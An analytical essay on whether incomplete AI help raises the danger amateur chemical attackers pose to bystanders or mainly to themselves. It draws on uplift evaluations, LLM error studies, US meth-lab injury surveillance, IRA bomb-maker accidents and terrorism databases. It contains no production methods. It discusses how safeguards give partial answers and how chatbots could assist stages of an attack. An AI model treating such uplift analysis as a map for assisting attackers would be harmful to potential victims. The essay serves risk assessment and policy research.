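# Does Partial AI Help Make Amateur Chemical Attackers More Dangerous to Others or Mainly to Themselves?

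## The question and the terms it needs

Chemical terrorism is the deliberate use of toxic chemicals by people outside government to injure, kill or frighten others. Attackers range from organised groups, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, to individuals working alone at home. Since late 2022, any of them has been able to ask a chatbot for help. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any technical subject. AI companies test their models for this sort of misuse, usually to find out whether a model would help an untrained person do something they could not have done with a search engine.

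AI help will often be partial, and some of it will be wrong. The effect of a mistake depends on where in the process it occurs. It may leave the amateur with something useless that harms nobody, or it may injure the amateur, the family in the flat next door, or the ambulance crew. So AI help can make amateur chemical attackers more dangerous to other people even if most of the people who get hurt are the attackers themselves.

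### Chemical weapons and ordinary chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the treaty that bans chemical weapons. According to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone makes or keeps it for a purpose the treaty does not permit, whether or not it is on the treaty's lists.

Military agents are chemicals that states developed as weapons. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the treaty's lists, called schedules, sort chemicals partly by how much legitimate use they have, and Schedule 1 covers those with little or none. Ordinary industrial chemicals may also be toxic, but factories, laboratories and households use them every day, so governments rely on rules about sale, storage and security. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* includes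 lone individuals and domestic settings among the ways chemical weapons could re-emerge, and notes that attackers have also used unlisted chemicals. Much of the public argument about AI concerns military agents, and its conclusions may be wrong for ordinary chemicals because the obstacles, legal controls and accidents are different.

### Uplift, amateurs and stages

*Uplift* is how much more a person can achieve with AI help than with other public tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). So a chatbot that repeats what a ten-minute search would have found gives almost no uplift, even if the transcript looks alarming.

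Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses: researchers at RAND, a policy institute, include any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the term to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. The paper also objects that the word implies improvement, although the measured effect of AI access can be zero or negative. This matters when the task is dangerous, because AI help could take someone further towards an attack while leaving them less safe than a search engine would have.

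*Incomplete uplift* is AI help that improves some stages of an attempt but leaves others unsolved or contains errors. The stages are acquisition, production and delivery. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, add research at the start and a separate step of turning material into a weapon, and they stress that an attacker has to master every stage. A University of Cambridge discussion of biological threats adds that some stages are more open to AI help than others, depending on what the person can already do.

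Gupta and colleagues also count personal protection as an element of the attack. They asked students to write attack plans, which nobody carried out, and had experts grade each element. But they grouped the attacker's protection with getting past defences, and did not separately score how likely a plan was to injure the person following it.

An *amateur*, or novice, is someone without professional training or supervised practice in the relevant chemistry. Study participants often have slightly more education than this definition suggests. For their chemical plans, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, and excluded anyone with a degree in it. This could affect the results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than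 complete novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

It also helps to distinguish knowledge from skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that most studies have tested whether AI helps people write plans or protocols, and far fewer have tested what people can do at a bench. Someone can gain a lot of knowledge and very little skill. That may be the worst combination for accidents, because it gets people as far as working with material they are not competent to handle.

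### How an attempt can end

Five outcomes matter:

- Attacker success: the attempt injures or kills the people the attacker was aiming at.
- Accidental self-injury: the person making or handling the material suffers unintended injury or death. Suicide does not count.
- Bystander injury: anyone else suffers unintended injury, including household members, neighbours and emergency responders.
- Harmless failure: the attempt stops without injuring anyone, and the person may try again.
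- Arrest: the police end the attempt, sometimes because an accident has drawn their attention.

These outcomes can overlap. An attacker may reach the target and be among the casualties, and an accident at home may injure both the maker and a child in the next room. The total number of outcomes can therefore exceed the number of attempts.

Showing that AI *caused* any of them also requires the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened in the same case without AI help. If an attacker would have got just as far with a search engine, AI added nothing to the harm, even if police find hundreds of messages to a chatbot. The same goes for an accident that would have happened anyway.

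### Why the help is incomplete

Sometimes the model lacks the information. Models learn from what people have recorded, and Bajema and Zarka note that good data on weapons is scarce, proprietary or classified. Much practical technique was never written down.

LLMs can produce fluent but false statements, usually called hallucinations, and Bajema and Zarka warn that people without expertise may struggle to tell accurate guidance from dangerous misinformation. *LabSafety Bench* (2024), a test of laboratory safety knowledge, included 404 realistic scenarios, and no model scored above 70% on identifying their hazards. Newer models would probably do better. In *PolyReal* (2026), a test built around polymer science, a model gave a valid safety warning about a laboratory bench but justified it by citing equipment that was not there. A reader could miss a real hazard while looking for the one the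 model described.

Safeguards also sometimes hold back part of the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as is safe on borderline requests, which older models would refuse outright. This can produce "non-actionable partial completions", answers meant to be no use for causing harm. OpenAI found that the remaining failures were less severe than those of its earlier model o3.

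Amateurs can often tell when a model has declined to answer or has answered vaguely, and they may then give up, look elsewhere or guess, but they get no such signal from an error. As models improve, the gaps left by missing knowledge and mistakes should shrink, while developers will still decide how much to withhold.

A user can receive a correct and complete answer and still fail to use it well. The clearest evidence comes from a medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some worked with one of three LLMs, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of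 cases, and the odds of success were 1.76 times higher in the group without the assigned models.

Part of the trouble was that people left out relevant information, as they did in the opening messages of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. But the models' replies included a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, and many users failed to pick it out. One user explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". In the most worrying example, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

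The models in this study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are well out of date, and diagnosing a written case is different from doing chemistry, so I would not apply the percentages here. But the gap between what a model can do alone and what an untrained person can do with its help still applies, and a test of the model alone cannot detect it.

### Three quantities that get mixed up

"More dangerous" can refer to the risk per attempt, the number of attempts, or the ratio of self-injury to injury of others. These can change independently.

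Formal risk models already separate the first two. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) writes the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the rate of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm if it does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) has the same structure and breaks the chance of success down further:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given that the attacker got through all the earlier ones. If AI doubles one of these chances, the product doubles too, but it stays close to zero if another stage is almost impossible. Both models count only the harm from successful attacks, so they leave out the harm done by an amateur who fails and poisons a neighbour.

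An example with invented figures shows how the three quantities can come apart:

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts per year | 100 | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt injures the attacker | 10% | 18% |
| Chance that an attempt injures someone else | 2% | 3% |
| Attempts that injure the attacker | 10 | 36 |
| Attempts that injure someone else | 2 | 6 |
| Ratio | 5 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

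Going by the ratio, the danger has shifted towards the attackers, yet three times as many attempts now injure somebody else. If AI had only doubled the number of attempts, without changing the attempts themselves, the ratio would have stayed at 5 to 1 while the injuries doubled.

The number of attempts is probably the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on what people want as well as what they can do. Bajema and Zarka argue that writing on AI and weapons tends to neglect intent, and note that conventional weapons are usually easier to get, use and control. A chatbot that makes chemistry look manageable might attract people who would otherwise have chosen another method or not attacked at all.

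### Two views of the danger

In *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jogalekar (2025) argues that AI and other computational tools make the production and use of nerve agents "marginally but consequentially more probable". Jogalekar accepts that this may not lead to a proliferation of basement laboratories, but worries that even a few more successful attacks could seriously disrupt a country's politics and social life. The article does not estimate the size of the increase.

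Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, is a leading proponent of the other view, that hands-on skill remains the barrier. She writes about biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she separates explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from *tacit knowledge*, which they gain through practice and often cannot put into words. Written instructions carry only explicit knowledge. An amateur with AI help therefore cannot spot the errors in what the model tells them, and would not gain from even flawless instructions the skill needed to follow them or adapt them to local conditions.

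Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where a Russian institute sent its anthrax weapon to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The plant's staff received extensive protocols and samples but still could not make it. Production took five years, and the staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. This is good evidence that documents alone are not enough, even for professionals, but weaker evidence about a lone amateur with a chemical, who is not trying to run a factory or keep an organism alive.

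Bajema and Zarka apply the argument to chemistry, drawing on a year of surveys, interviews and workshops with experts. They conclude that AI may slightly lower the barrier for newcomers to chemical weapons but does not change the calculation for most. Several of their interviewees thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. These findings are expert judgement from 2025, and Bajema and Zarka expect the need for human skill to fall if AI and robotics converge.

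In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject this reassurance, again for biology, and argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. By contrast, Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, want claims about AI-enabled weapons tested against data on real incidents before they drive policy. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, takes a position between the two, arguing that AI leaves the physical constraints in place but changes how people prepare in the early stages and makes that preparation easier to hide.

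The two main views conflict less than they seem to. Jogalekar describes a small rise in the chance of rare successes, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains why most attempts fail. Nearly every amateur could still fail even if the few successes became more common. The two disagree mainly about how much of the missing skill a model can supply, which is a question for experiments.

But neither view settles what happens to the people who fail. An attacker's lack of skill does protect the intended victims, as the tacit-knowledge argument holds. But the skill needed for a chemical attack includes handling toxic material safely. Bajema and Zarka list accidental exposure among the high risks of chemical weapons work, and say that AI cannot eliminate the dangers of handling toxic chemicals. An amateur who is too unskilled to carry out an attack may well be injured in the attempt.

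## Accident records of illicit drug makers and bomb-makers

Amateur chemical attacks are too rare to give a reliable accident rate. The closest large comparison group is illicit drug makers, many of them untrained, who work with hazardous chemicals in kitchens, sheds and motel rooms. Thousands of people in the US made drugs this way in the early 2000s, and a federal agency collected records of the resulting chemical accidents. Bomb-makers are a smaller group, but they share the attacker's aim of hurting people, and some evidence exists on whether they have fewer accidents as they gain experience.

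Almost all of these records predate chatbots, but they help show who gets hurt when amateurs handle dangerous material and how the injuries change when the work becomes easier.

### How the US counted chemical incidents

The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), a federal public health agency, tracked hazardous substance incidents through two successive systems. Hazardous Substances Emergency Events Surveillance (HSEES) ran from 1991 to 2009. The National Toxic Substance Incidents Program (NTSIP) replaced it in 2010 and closed in 2014, when its funding ended. *National Toxic Substances Incidents Program* (Melnikova, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes how health departments in the states participating in NTSIP gathered reports from police, poison centres, environmental agencies, the media and other sources, then entered them in a shared database.

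Both systems counted releases of hazardous substances, so finding an intact laboratory was not enough for an entry. The records cover fires, spills, leaks during raids and releases during thefts of chemicals, but they omit laboratories that operated without a release. If 7% of recorded incidents caused injuries, that figure is a poor guide to the risk per laboratory or per batch.

NTSIP was also narrower than HSEES. It dropped "threatened" releases, where nothing had yet escaped, and it left out incidents in homes unless they led to a public health action such as an evacuation. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues warn that these differences make the two systems hard to compare. This matters because the most interesting change, discussed below, happened around the time of the switch.

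Neither system had a category for the makers. Staff classified injured people as responders, employees or members of the public, and counted the makers as members of the public, along with their partners, children and neighbours.

### Who got hurt

Melnikova, Orr and colleagues, in *Injuries from Methamphetamine-Related Chemical Incidents*, analysed the five states with complete records for 2001 to 2012: Louisiana, New York, Oregon, Utah and Wisconsin. They found 1,325 incidents linked to methamphetamine production, of which 87 (7%) caused injuries. The 162 injured people were:

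- 97 members of the public (60%), including 26 children
- 42 law enforcement officers (26%)
- 14 employees, such as staff at motels and treatment centres (9%)
- 7 firefighters (4%)
- 1 responder of unspecified type, and 1 person whose category is unknown

It would be a mistake to treat the 97 members of the public as makers. Take away the children and 71 people remain. Even if all of them were makers, and the person of unknown category was too, makers would account for only 72 of the 162 injured people, or 44%. The real share is almost certainly lower, since some of those adults must have been relatives or neighbours. So for every maker who got hurt, at least 1.25 other people did too. (This counts every child as a bystander, which may be wrong for a few teenagers.)

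Other analyses of the same surveillance data cover more states. They overlap, so their totals cannot be added together.

| Period and coverage | Incidents | Share with injuries | People injured | Responders | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996–1999, HSEES states | 112 | 53% | 155 | 51% | – |
| January 2000–June 2004, 16 states | 1,791 | 31% | 947 | 56% (police alone) | 33% |
| 2001–2008, 18 states | – | almost 25% | 902 | 61% | about 33% |
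| 2001–2012, five states | 1,325 | 7% | 162 | 31% | 60% |

The share of incidents that caused injuries varies widely, and change over time could explain part of this but not all of it. In the five states, fewer than 5% of incidents between 2001 and 2004 caused injuries. Using the same system, Cooper, Rice and colleagues (2005), in *Acute Public Health Consequences of Methamphetamine Laboratories*, found injuries in 31% of incidents across 16 states in almost the same years.

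The most likely explanation is that some states recorded much milder injuries than others. Cooper, Rice and colleagues counted 348 headaches among 947 injured people, compared with 11 among 162 in the five-state analysis. A state whose health department had close ties with the police may have recorded every officer who felt unwell after a raid. Reporting was voluntary, and Melnikova, Orr and colleagues note that data quality differed between states for reasons like this. None of these percentages should be used in a risk model as a general chance of injury.

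The same reporting habits probably inflate the share of responders, because a police officer has more reason than a drug maker to report a sore throat. But responders did face a real hazard, mainly because they often went in without knowing what was there. In *Public Health Consequences Among First Responders to Emergency Events*, Cooper, Souther and colleagues (2000) looked at 79 injured responders, of whom 55 were police officers. Of the 67 whose equipment was on record, 57 had worn no protection.

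In one of their cases, from April 1996, two people were making the drug in an apartment when an explosion and fire burned one of them. Fumes from the fire affected three ambulance workers and two police officers. Nobody told the hospital what had caused the burns, and three staff members fell ill while treating the patient, bringing the number of people who became ill while helping to eight.

Neighbours were more often evacuated for a few hours than injured. In the 16-state study, 55% of the incidents with a known location happened in private households. Authorities ordered evacuations in 255 incidents and moved at least 2,732 people. A typical evacuation involved about five people and lasted three hours. In Iowa in 2002, a flash fire in an apartment injured the three young people making the drug there, and 24 other residents had to leave the building.

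### Who got hurt badly

Counting everyone who reported a symptom makes the maker look like a minor victim. Severity gives a different picture.

Thrasher, Von Derau and Burgess, in *Health Effects from Reported Exposure to Methamphetamine Labs*, provide the best evidence, because they separated makers from everyone else. They searched the records of Washington State's poison centre for 1999 to 2004 and found 198 people with symptoms after exposure to a known or suspected laboratory. Hospitals admitted:

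- 9 of 21 makers (43%)
- 1 of 31 law enforcement officers (3%)
- 3 of 120 other adults (3%)
- 1 of 26 children (4% in the paper's table, though its abstract gives 8%)

Makers were only 11% of the people in the study but 9 of the 14 who needed hospital admission, and they had all seven of the skin burns. This is most likely because 18 of the 21 makers were at a laboratory with a chemical process under way, compared with 1 of the 31 officers and 9 of the 120 other adults. Many of the others had come across idle equipment or had moved into a home where someone had once made drugs.

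The 43% figure is still too high as an estimate of how often injured makers need hospital admission. Thrasher and colleagues note that makers may avoid medical care for minor symptoms, so those who appear in the records are likely to be the worst cases. They also could not confirm that every call involved a real laboratory, and some of the public's headaches may have come from anxiety. Both problems exaggerate the gap between makers and everyone else, but only a large number of unrecorded mild cases would close it. If the 21 makers were only a fifth of those with symptoms, and none of the others needed admission, the rate would fall to about 9%, still about three times the rate for officers and other adults.

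Deaths were rare in every group. Cooper, Rice and colleagues counted nine among 947 injured people. In one case, in Minnesota in 2004, a camper fire burned two men who were making the drug, and one of them died. The five-state analysis found two deaths: an adult in a laboratory, who may have been a maker, and a law enforcement official.

Children are the main exception to the idea that bystanders suffer only minor injuries. In the five states, 19 of the 26 injured children needed hospital treatment. Melnikova, Orr and colleagues also write that hospitals *admitted* 19 children, but their own table shows that the number was at most 18, with only 15 admissions of any age before 2008 and three known injured children from 2008 on. The number of children with serious injuries is therefore uncertain.

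Who is most at risk depends on what one counts. Most of the people hurt were probably not makers, but a maker was far more likely than anyone else to need hospitalization.

### When materials became scarce and the work became easier

Two changes in the US made these records something like a natural experiment. In 2005 and 2006, states and then the federal government restricted retail sales of the drug's main raw materials. Around 2008, makers found ways to evade the restrictions, and a simpler, small-scale method of making the drug became popular.

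Melnikova, Orr and colleagues divide their data into three periods to match. Because the periods differ in length, the table below gives some of their counts as yearly averages. The incident totals are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

| Five states | 2001–2004 | 2005–2007 | 2008–2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents per year | about 167 | about 73 | about 87 |
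| Share of incidents with injuries | 4.8% | 5.0% | 10.1% |
| Incidents with injuries per year | 8.0 | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| People injured per year | 14.3 | 14.7 | 12.2 |
| People injured per incident with injuries | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| People with burns, whole period | 14 | 3 | 27 |
| Hospital admissions, whole period | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| Largest possible share of makers among the injured | 23% | 39% | 69% |

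After the sales restrictions, the number of incidents fell by more than half, while the share that caused injuries stayed at about 5%. One would expect this if the restrictions reduced the number of people making the drug but did not change how dangerous it was to make. The number of people injured each year did not fall, because harmful incidents in the middle period injured an average of four people each. But there were only 11 such incidents, so one or two bad ones could explain the high average.

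The later change is more relevant to AI. After the simpler practice spread, the share of incidents with injuries doubled, and burns and hospital admissions rose sharply. But the number of people injured per year fell slightly, because each incident that caused injuries hurt fewer people.

The victims seem to have changed too. Makers could have been at most 23% of the injured before 2005 and at most 69% after 2008, though the actual shares are unknown. Over the full 12 years, 42 of the 44 people with burns were members of the public and none were police officers. All the people burned in the Washington study were makers, so it is reasonable to guess that many of these were too.

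The switch from HSEES to NTSIP came in 2010, in the middle of the last period. NTSIP left out threatened releases and many incidents in homes, which would reduce the total number of incidents and raise the percentage with injuries even if nothing had changed in the laboratories. This could explain part of the doubling, but it is much harder to see how leaving out incidents could raise the number of people with burns from 3 to 27 or the number of admissions from 4 to 21. Known injuries to children fell from eight to three, but that fall may not be real because all 12 people of unknown age belong to the last period.

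Makers regained access to materials at about the same time as the new practice spread, so the data cannot separate the two effects. I would guess that access explains most of the rise in incidents and the new practice most of the rise in burns.

Making a dangerous task easier does not necessarily make it safer. A simpler method can remove the difficulty that used to deter beginners while leaving the hazard in place or adding a new one. If AI help worked the same way, it would probably lead to more attempts by less capable people, with a larger share of the harm falling on them and anyone else in the room.

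But the comparison is loose in two respects. First, the new practice was a different way of working, with its own dangers, while a chatbot may only explain an existing procedure more clearly. Clearer explanations could even reduce accidents if the safety advice is correct and the reader follows it. Second, working on a small scale probably limited the harm to other people. A drug maker may be content with a small amount, but someone who wants mass casualties has a reason to attempt more.

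Incidents fell when the 2005 sales restrictions made materials harder to get, even though the know-how remained. Oregon went further in 2006 by requiring a prescription, and afterwards police seized fewer laboratories and the state reported fewer incidents. Mississippi did the same in 2010 and also saw fewer seizures, but incidents then increased in neighbouring Louisiana. Restricting access to materials can therefore hold back people who know what to do, at least until they find another supplier.

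### Drug laboratories today

Small drug laboratories have mostly disappeared from the US. DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025) describes cartels that produce methamphetamine in Mexico and traffic it into the US. Europe still has many laboratories. According to *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026) by the EU's drugs agency, EUDA, member states dismantled 252 methamphetamine laboratories (184 of them in Czechia), 110 amphetamine laboratories and 59 MDMA laboratories in 2024.

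The most useful recent detail comes from the Dutch police's annual overview. *Nationaal Overzicht Drugslocaties 2025* (Nationale politie, 2026) lists 142 production sites for synthetic drugs, heroin and cocaine in 2025, down from 167 in 2024 but well above the 93 in 2021. Some were "kitchen labs" and others were close to industrial. Of the 142 sites, 64% were in residential areas, up from 58% the year before. In March 2025, a fire during methamphetamine production in a Heemstede apartment forced the evacuation of the whole housing complex.

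The Dutch police have also counted dangerous incidents at drug laboratories. Menterwolde.info's *Aantal ongelukken met drugslabs dit jaar verdubbeld* reports 14 in one year, double the number in 2021, with three deaths. The pace had picked up by the first half of 2024, for which Security Management's *Aantal gevaarlijke incidenten met drugslabs neemt toe* lists 13 incidents, with ten people dead and five injured. Nine of the 13 were fires or explosions, two involved toxic fumes, and in two the police found highly flammable or explosive chemicals before anything had happened.

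The Dutch count contains twice as many deaths as injuries, which is strange because injured survivors outnumbered the dead by about a hundred to one in the US data. The Dutch count probably includes only serious accidents, and people with lesser injuries may leave before the police arrive. It also does not separate makers from neighbours among the dead, so it cannot show which group bears more of the risk. But it does show that accidents are not limited to beginners, since the police describe this production as the work of organised crime, run for profit.

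The number of dismantled laboratories is a poor guide to how much is being produced. *Methamphetamine supply in Asia*, by the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC), reports that seizures of the drug in Asia reached a record in 2024, while the number of dismantled laboratories was the lowest in two decades. UNODC suggests that production may have moved to countries with weaker enforcement, or that countries are failing to report what they find. In Europe, UNODC found that the number of dismantled laboratories rose between 2013 and 2023, which could mean more laboratories, better policing or both.

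### Bomb-makers and experience

If practice makes people safer, AI help that brings in beginners should raise the average accident rate. The best-known evidence on this comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the armed group that fought British rule in Northern Ireland.

The Independent's *Terrorists killed by their own devices* (1996) estimates that the IRA lost about 120 members to premature explosions or accidental shootings. The article does not separate the two, so the number killed by their own bombs is somewhat lower. Accidental explosions were common enough in the 1970s that people in Belfast called them "own goals". In the late 1970s the IRA changed its bombs to make them safer to handle, and by the 1990s such deaths had become rare.

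The fall in deaths probably reflects learning, but the article doesn't give the number of bombs the IRA made. If the group made fewer bombs in later years, deaths would have fallen even at a constant accident rate. There is also a survivor effect, because careless bomb-makers die or go to prison early. Those who remain will be more careful on average, even if no individual has improved.

The deaths in England fit the learning explanation better. Before February 1996, only three IRA members had died in such accidents there. Two of them, who died in 1991, were inexperienced. They were 18 and 26, and the older one had belonged to the IRA for less than a year. They died more than a decade after the group as a whole had become safer, so an organisation can learn a great deal without every new recruit benefiting.

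The IRA could compare many bombs, work out what had gone wrong and pass on the result. A lone amateur has no colleagues to learn from and may discover a mistake only by having an accident. A chatbot could in principle supply some of the missing experience, but not the tacit part. Even training does not remove the danger completely, as the accidents inside Aum Shinrikyo show.

These accidents also killed other people. In 1970, a bomb exploded while IRA members were making it in a Londonderry house, killing three of them and two women who lived there. In the early 1970s, an explosion in east Belfast demolished several houses and killed four IRA members and four local people. In 1993, a bomb meant for loyalist extremists exploded as an IRA member planted it in a fish shop on the Shankill Road, killing him and nine Protestants. Together, these three explosions killed eight IRA members and 15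 other people, but they are among the worst cases, and the article does not give the number of other explosions that killed only the bomber.

More recent American data includes little about accidents. *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* (Benda and Doctor, 2025) covers 110 federal cases from 2009 to 2024 in which prosecutors charged someone with a terrorist bomb plot or attack. Police and intelligence agencies foiled about 88 of them (80%), about 12 succeeded (11%), and about 10 failed because of a technical or operational problem (9%). So of the roughly 22 attacks that went ahead, nearly half failed.

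There is no separate figure for bombers who injured themselves, and Benda and Doctor's selection criteria would exclude the worst accidents. They included a case only if a named person faced a federal charge. Prosecutors do not charge the dead, so someone who died alone while making a bomb would not appear. An injured survivor would appear only if prosecutors could also show a terrorist motive.

The same rule makes arrest look more common than it is, because a plot that someone quietly abandoned leads to no charge either. Arrest still clearly matters. In 38 of the cases, the defendants had gathered materials but had not got far enough for the researchers to tell how they meant to deliver a bomb. In Portland in 2010, a man tried to set off what he wrongly believed was a vehicle bomb. Many of these plotters may never have handled anything that could have hurt them, so early arrest prevents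 self-injury as well as attacks.

### What carries over to chemical attackers

The biggest gap in these records is the number of people who had no accident. *An Investigation into the Prevalence of Methamphetamine Related Enquiries to Local Government* cites an estimate that police discover only one in ten clandestine drug laboratories. Cooper, Rice and colleagues cite another estimate, that fires and explosions lead to the discovery of 20% to 30% of known laboratories. If both were right, only 2% to 3% of all laboratories would be discovered through a fire or explosion. This figure is only an illustration, because the estimates were made decades apart and neither is solid, but it shows how a hazard that looks routine among known laboratories could be uncommon among all laboratories.

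Repetition makes the numbers harder to transfer. A drug maker may produce dozens of batches, while an attacker might try once. If each batch has the same chance p of causing an accident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one accident in n batches is:

P(at least one accident) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each batch carries a 1% chance of an accident. After 50 batches, a maker has about a 39% chance of having had at least one, while an attacker who faces the same hazard once has a 1% chance. Applying a per-laboratory accident rate to a single attempt could therefore overstate the danger to the attacker many times over.

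However, the risk of an accident probably falls with practice, so an attacker who makes only one attempt makes it when the risk is highest. An attacker who fails harmlessly may also try again, which makes their situation more like a drug maker's. I don't know of data showing how quickly the risk falls with practice in illicit chemistry.

Drug use is another difference between drug makers and attackers. *Injury associated with methamphetamine use*, a review of the research, notes that many makers may be heavy users, and that researchers have described them regularly taking risks with dangerous chemicals. A sober and cautious attacker might have fewer accidents. The review also describes the literature on laboratory injuries as largely descriptive or inferential, which still seems fair.

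The materials also differ, so the comparison may understate the danger to other people. Toxic fumes are an unwanted side effect of making drugs, whereas a chemical attacker wants to make something that injures people. The closer the attacker gets to success, the more harm an accident could do to the household, the neighbours and the ambulance crew. Bomb-makers often intend to injure people too, but a bomb does most of its damage at once, while a toxic chemical can affect people who arrive later, as it did at the hospital in 1996.

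For these reasons, the percentages in this section should not be applied directly to chemical attackers. The pattern seems more likely to carry over: the person doing the work faces the highest risk of serious injury, and several other people may be exposed to lesser harm, often without knowing what the hazard is.

It would also be hard to tell whether AI is changing that pattern in the US. NTSIP closed eight years before the first popular chatbots appeared, although a few states kept collecting data for a while. Poison centres still take calls, but Thrasher and colleagues had to find their cases by searching staff notes for the phrase "meth lab". The same kind of search would find accidents involving a chatbot only if someone had asked the patient about it and written down the answer.

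## What databases of chemical terrorism show

Drug makers and bomb-makers are only a stand-in for chemical attackers. Two databases cover the attackers themselves and are useful for showing how often people try, what sort of chemical they use and how rarely they kill anyone. They are much less useful for showing who got hurt, because the published totals combine attackers, victims and bystanders. Readers can't use those totals to calculate the ratio of self-injury to injury of others.

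### Two databases with different rules

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiles both databases from public sources such as news reports.

*Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a database of 517 events from 1990 to 2017 in which people outside government pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The database, called Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), counts all four weapon types together and includes plots that never became attacks. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal* describes the newer Violent Non-State Actor (VNSA) Event Database as the online version of POICN, so agreement between studies of the two isn't independent confirmation.

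*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found 565 events in the VNSA database up to 2020, of which 434 involved chemicals. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports that the total number of events had reached 593 by 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the other 309 never got that far, for example because the police stepped in or the plotters gave up.

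The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) is much larger, with more than 200,000 attacks of all kinds since 1970, but it excludes plots. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), an attack counts only if the attackers were "out the door", on their way to carry it out. An attack that fails after that point is still included, but planning and buying supplies are not enough.

At least three groups have used the GTD to study chemical attacks:

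- Santos, Zahran and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Chemical Terrorism Incidents Collected by the Global Terrorism Database, 1970-2015*, found 292 chemical incidents among 156,772 (0.19%).
- DeLuca, Chai and colleagues (2020), in *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks*, found 383 from 1970 to 2017.
- Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, found 353.

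*Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a review of American policy by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, relies mainly on POICN. It counts about 400 chemical incidents from 1990 to 2020, roughly half of which led to the use of a chemical.

The results in the table differ widely. The casualty figures in the fifth row are approximate because they come from multiplying the published averages by the number of incidents.

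| Database and period | What the study counted | Events | Deaths | Injured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VNSA, 1990–2020 | Chemical plots and attacks | 434 | 965 | 7,540 |
| VNSA, 1990–2024 | Attacks and attempts, all four weapon types | 284 | 546 | at least 5,845 |
| POICN, 1990–2020 | Chemical uses | about 200 | 150 to over 900 | 2,400 to about 6,600 |
| GTD, 1970–2017 | Chemical attacks | 383 | – | – |
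| GTD, 1970–2015 | Chemical attacks | 292 | about 2,000 | about 14,900 |
| GTD, 1970–2021 | Chemical attacks | 353 | 44 | 996 |

### Why the totals disagree

One reason is that some studies count plots along with attacks. Tin and colleagues give averages of 2.22 deaths and 17.37 injuries per chemical "attack", but they divided the casualties by all 434 chemical events, including plots in which nobody released anything. If attackers used a chemical in about half of those events, as in POICN, the averages per use would be about twice as high.

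Tin and colleagues also seem to have used each event's total casualties, which would include people the attackers shot or blew up in the same incident. Binder counted only people who died from the effects of CBRN materials and found 546. Tin and colleagues report 980 deaths across all weapon types, although their data stops four years earlier than Binder's.

War explains another large part of the disagreement. At least 122 of the 284 attacks Binder counted (43%) took place amid an active insurgency, in countries such as Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. An armed group that holds territory has money, space and time that someone working at home lacks, so these attacks are a poor guide to amateurs. The GTD includes many such attacks but marks them as possible insurgency, so researchers must decide whether to keep them.

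Casualty reports from war zones are also unreliable. The National Academies give a range of 150 to over 900 deaths partly because they doubt some of the reports. One describes a 1996 attack by Cambodia's Khmer Rouge insurgents that reportedly killed 200 people, more than the entire lower estimate.

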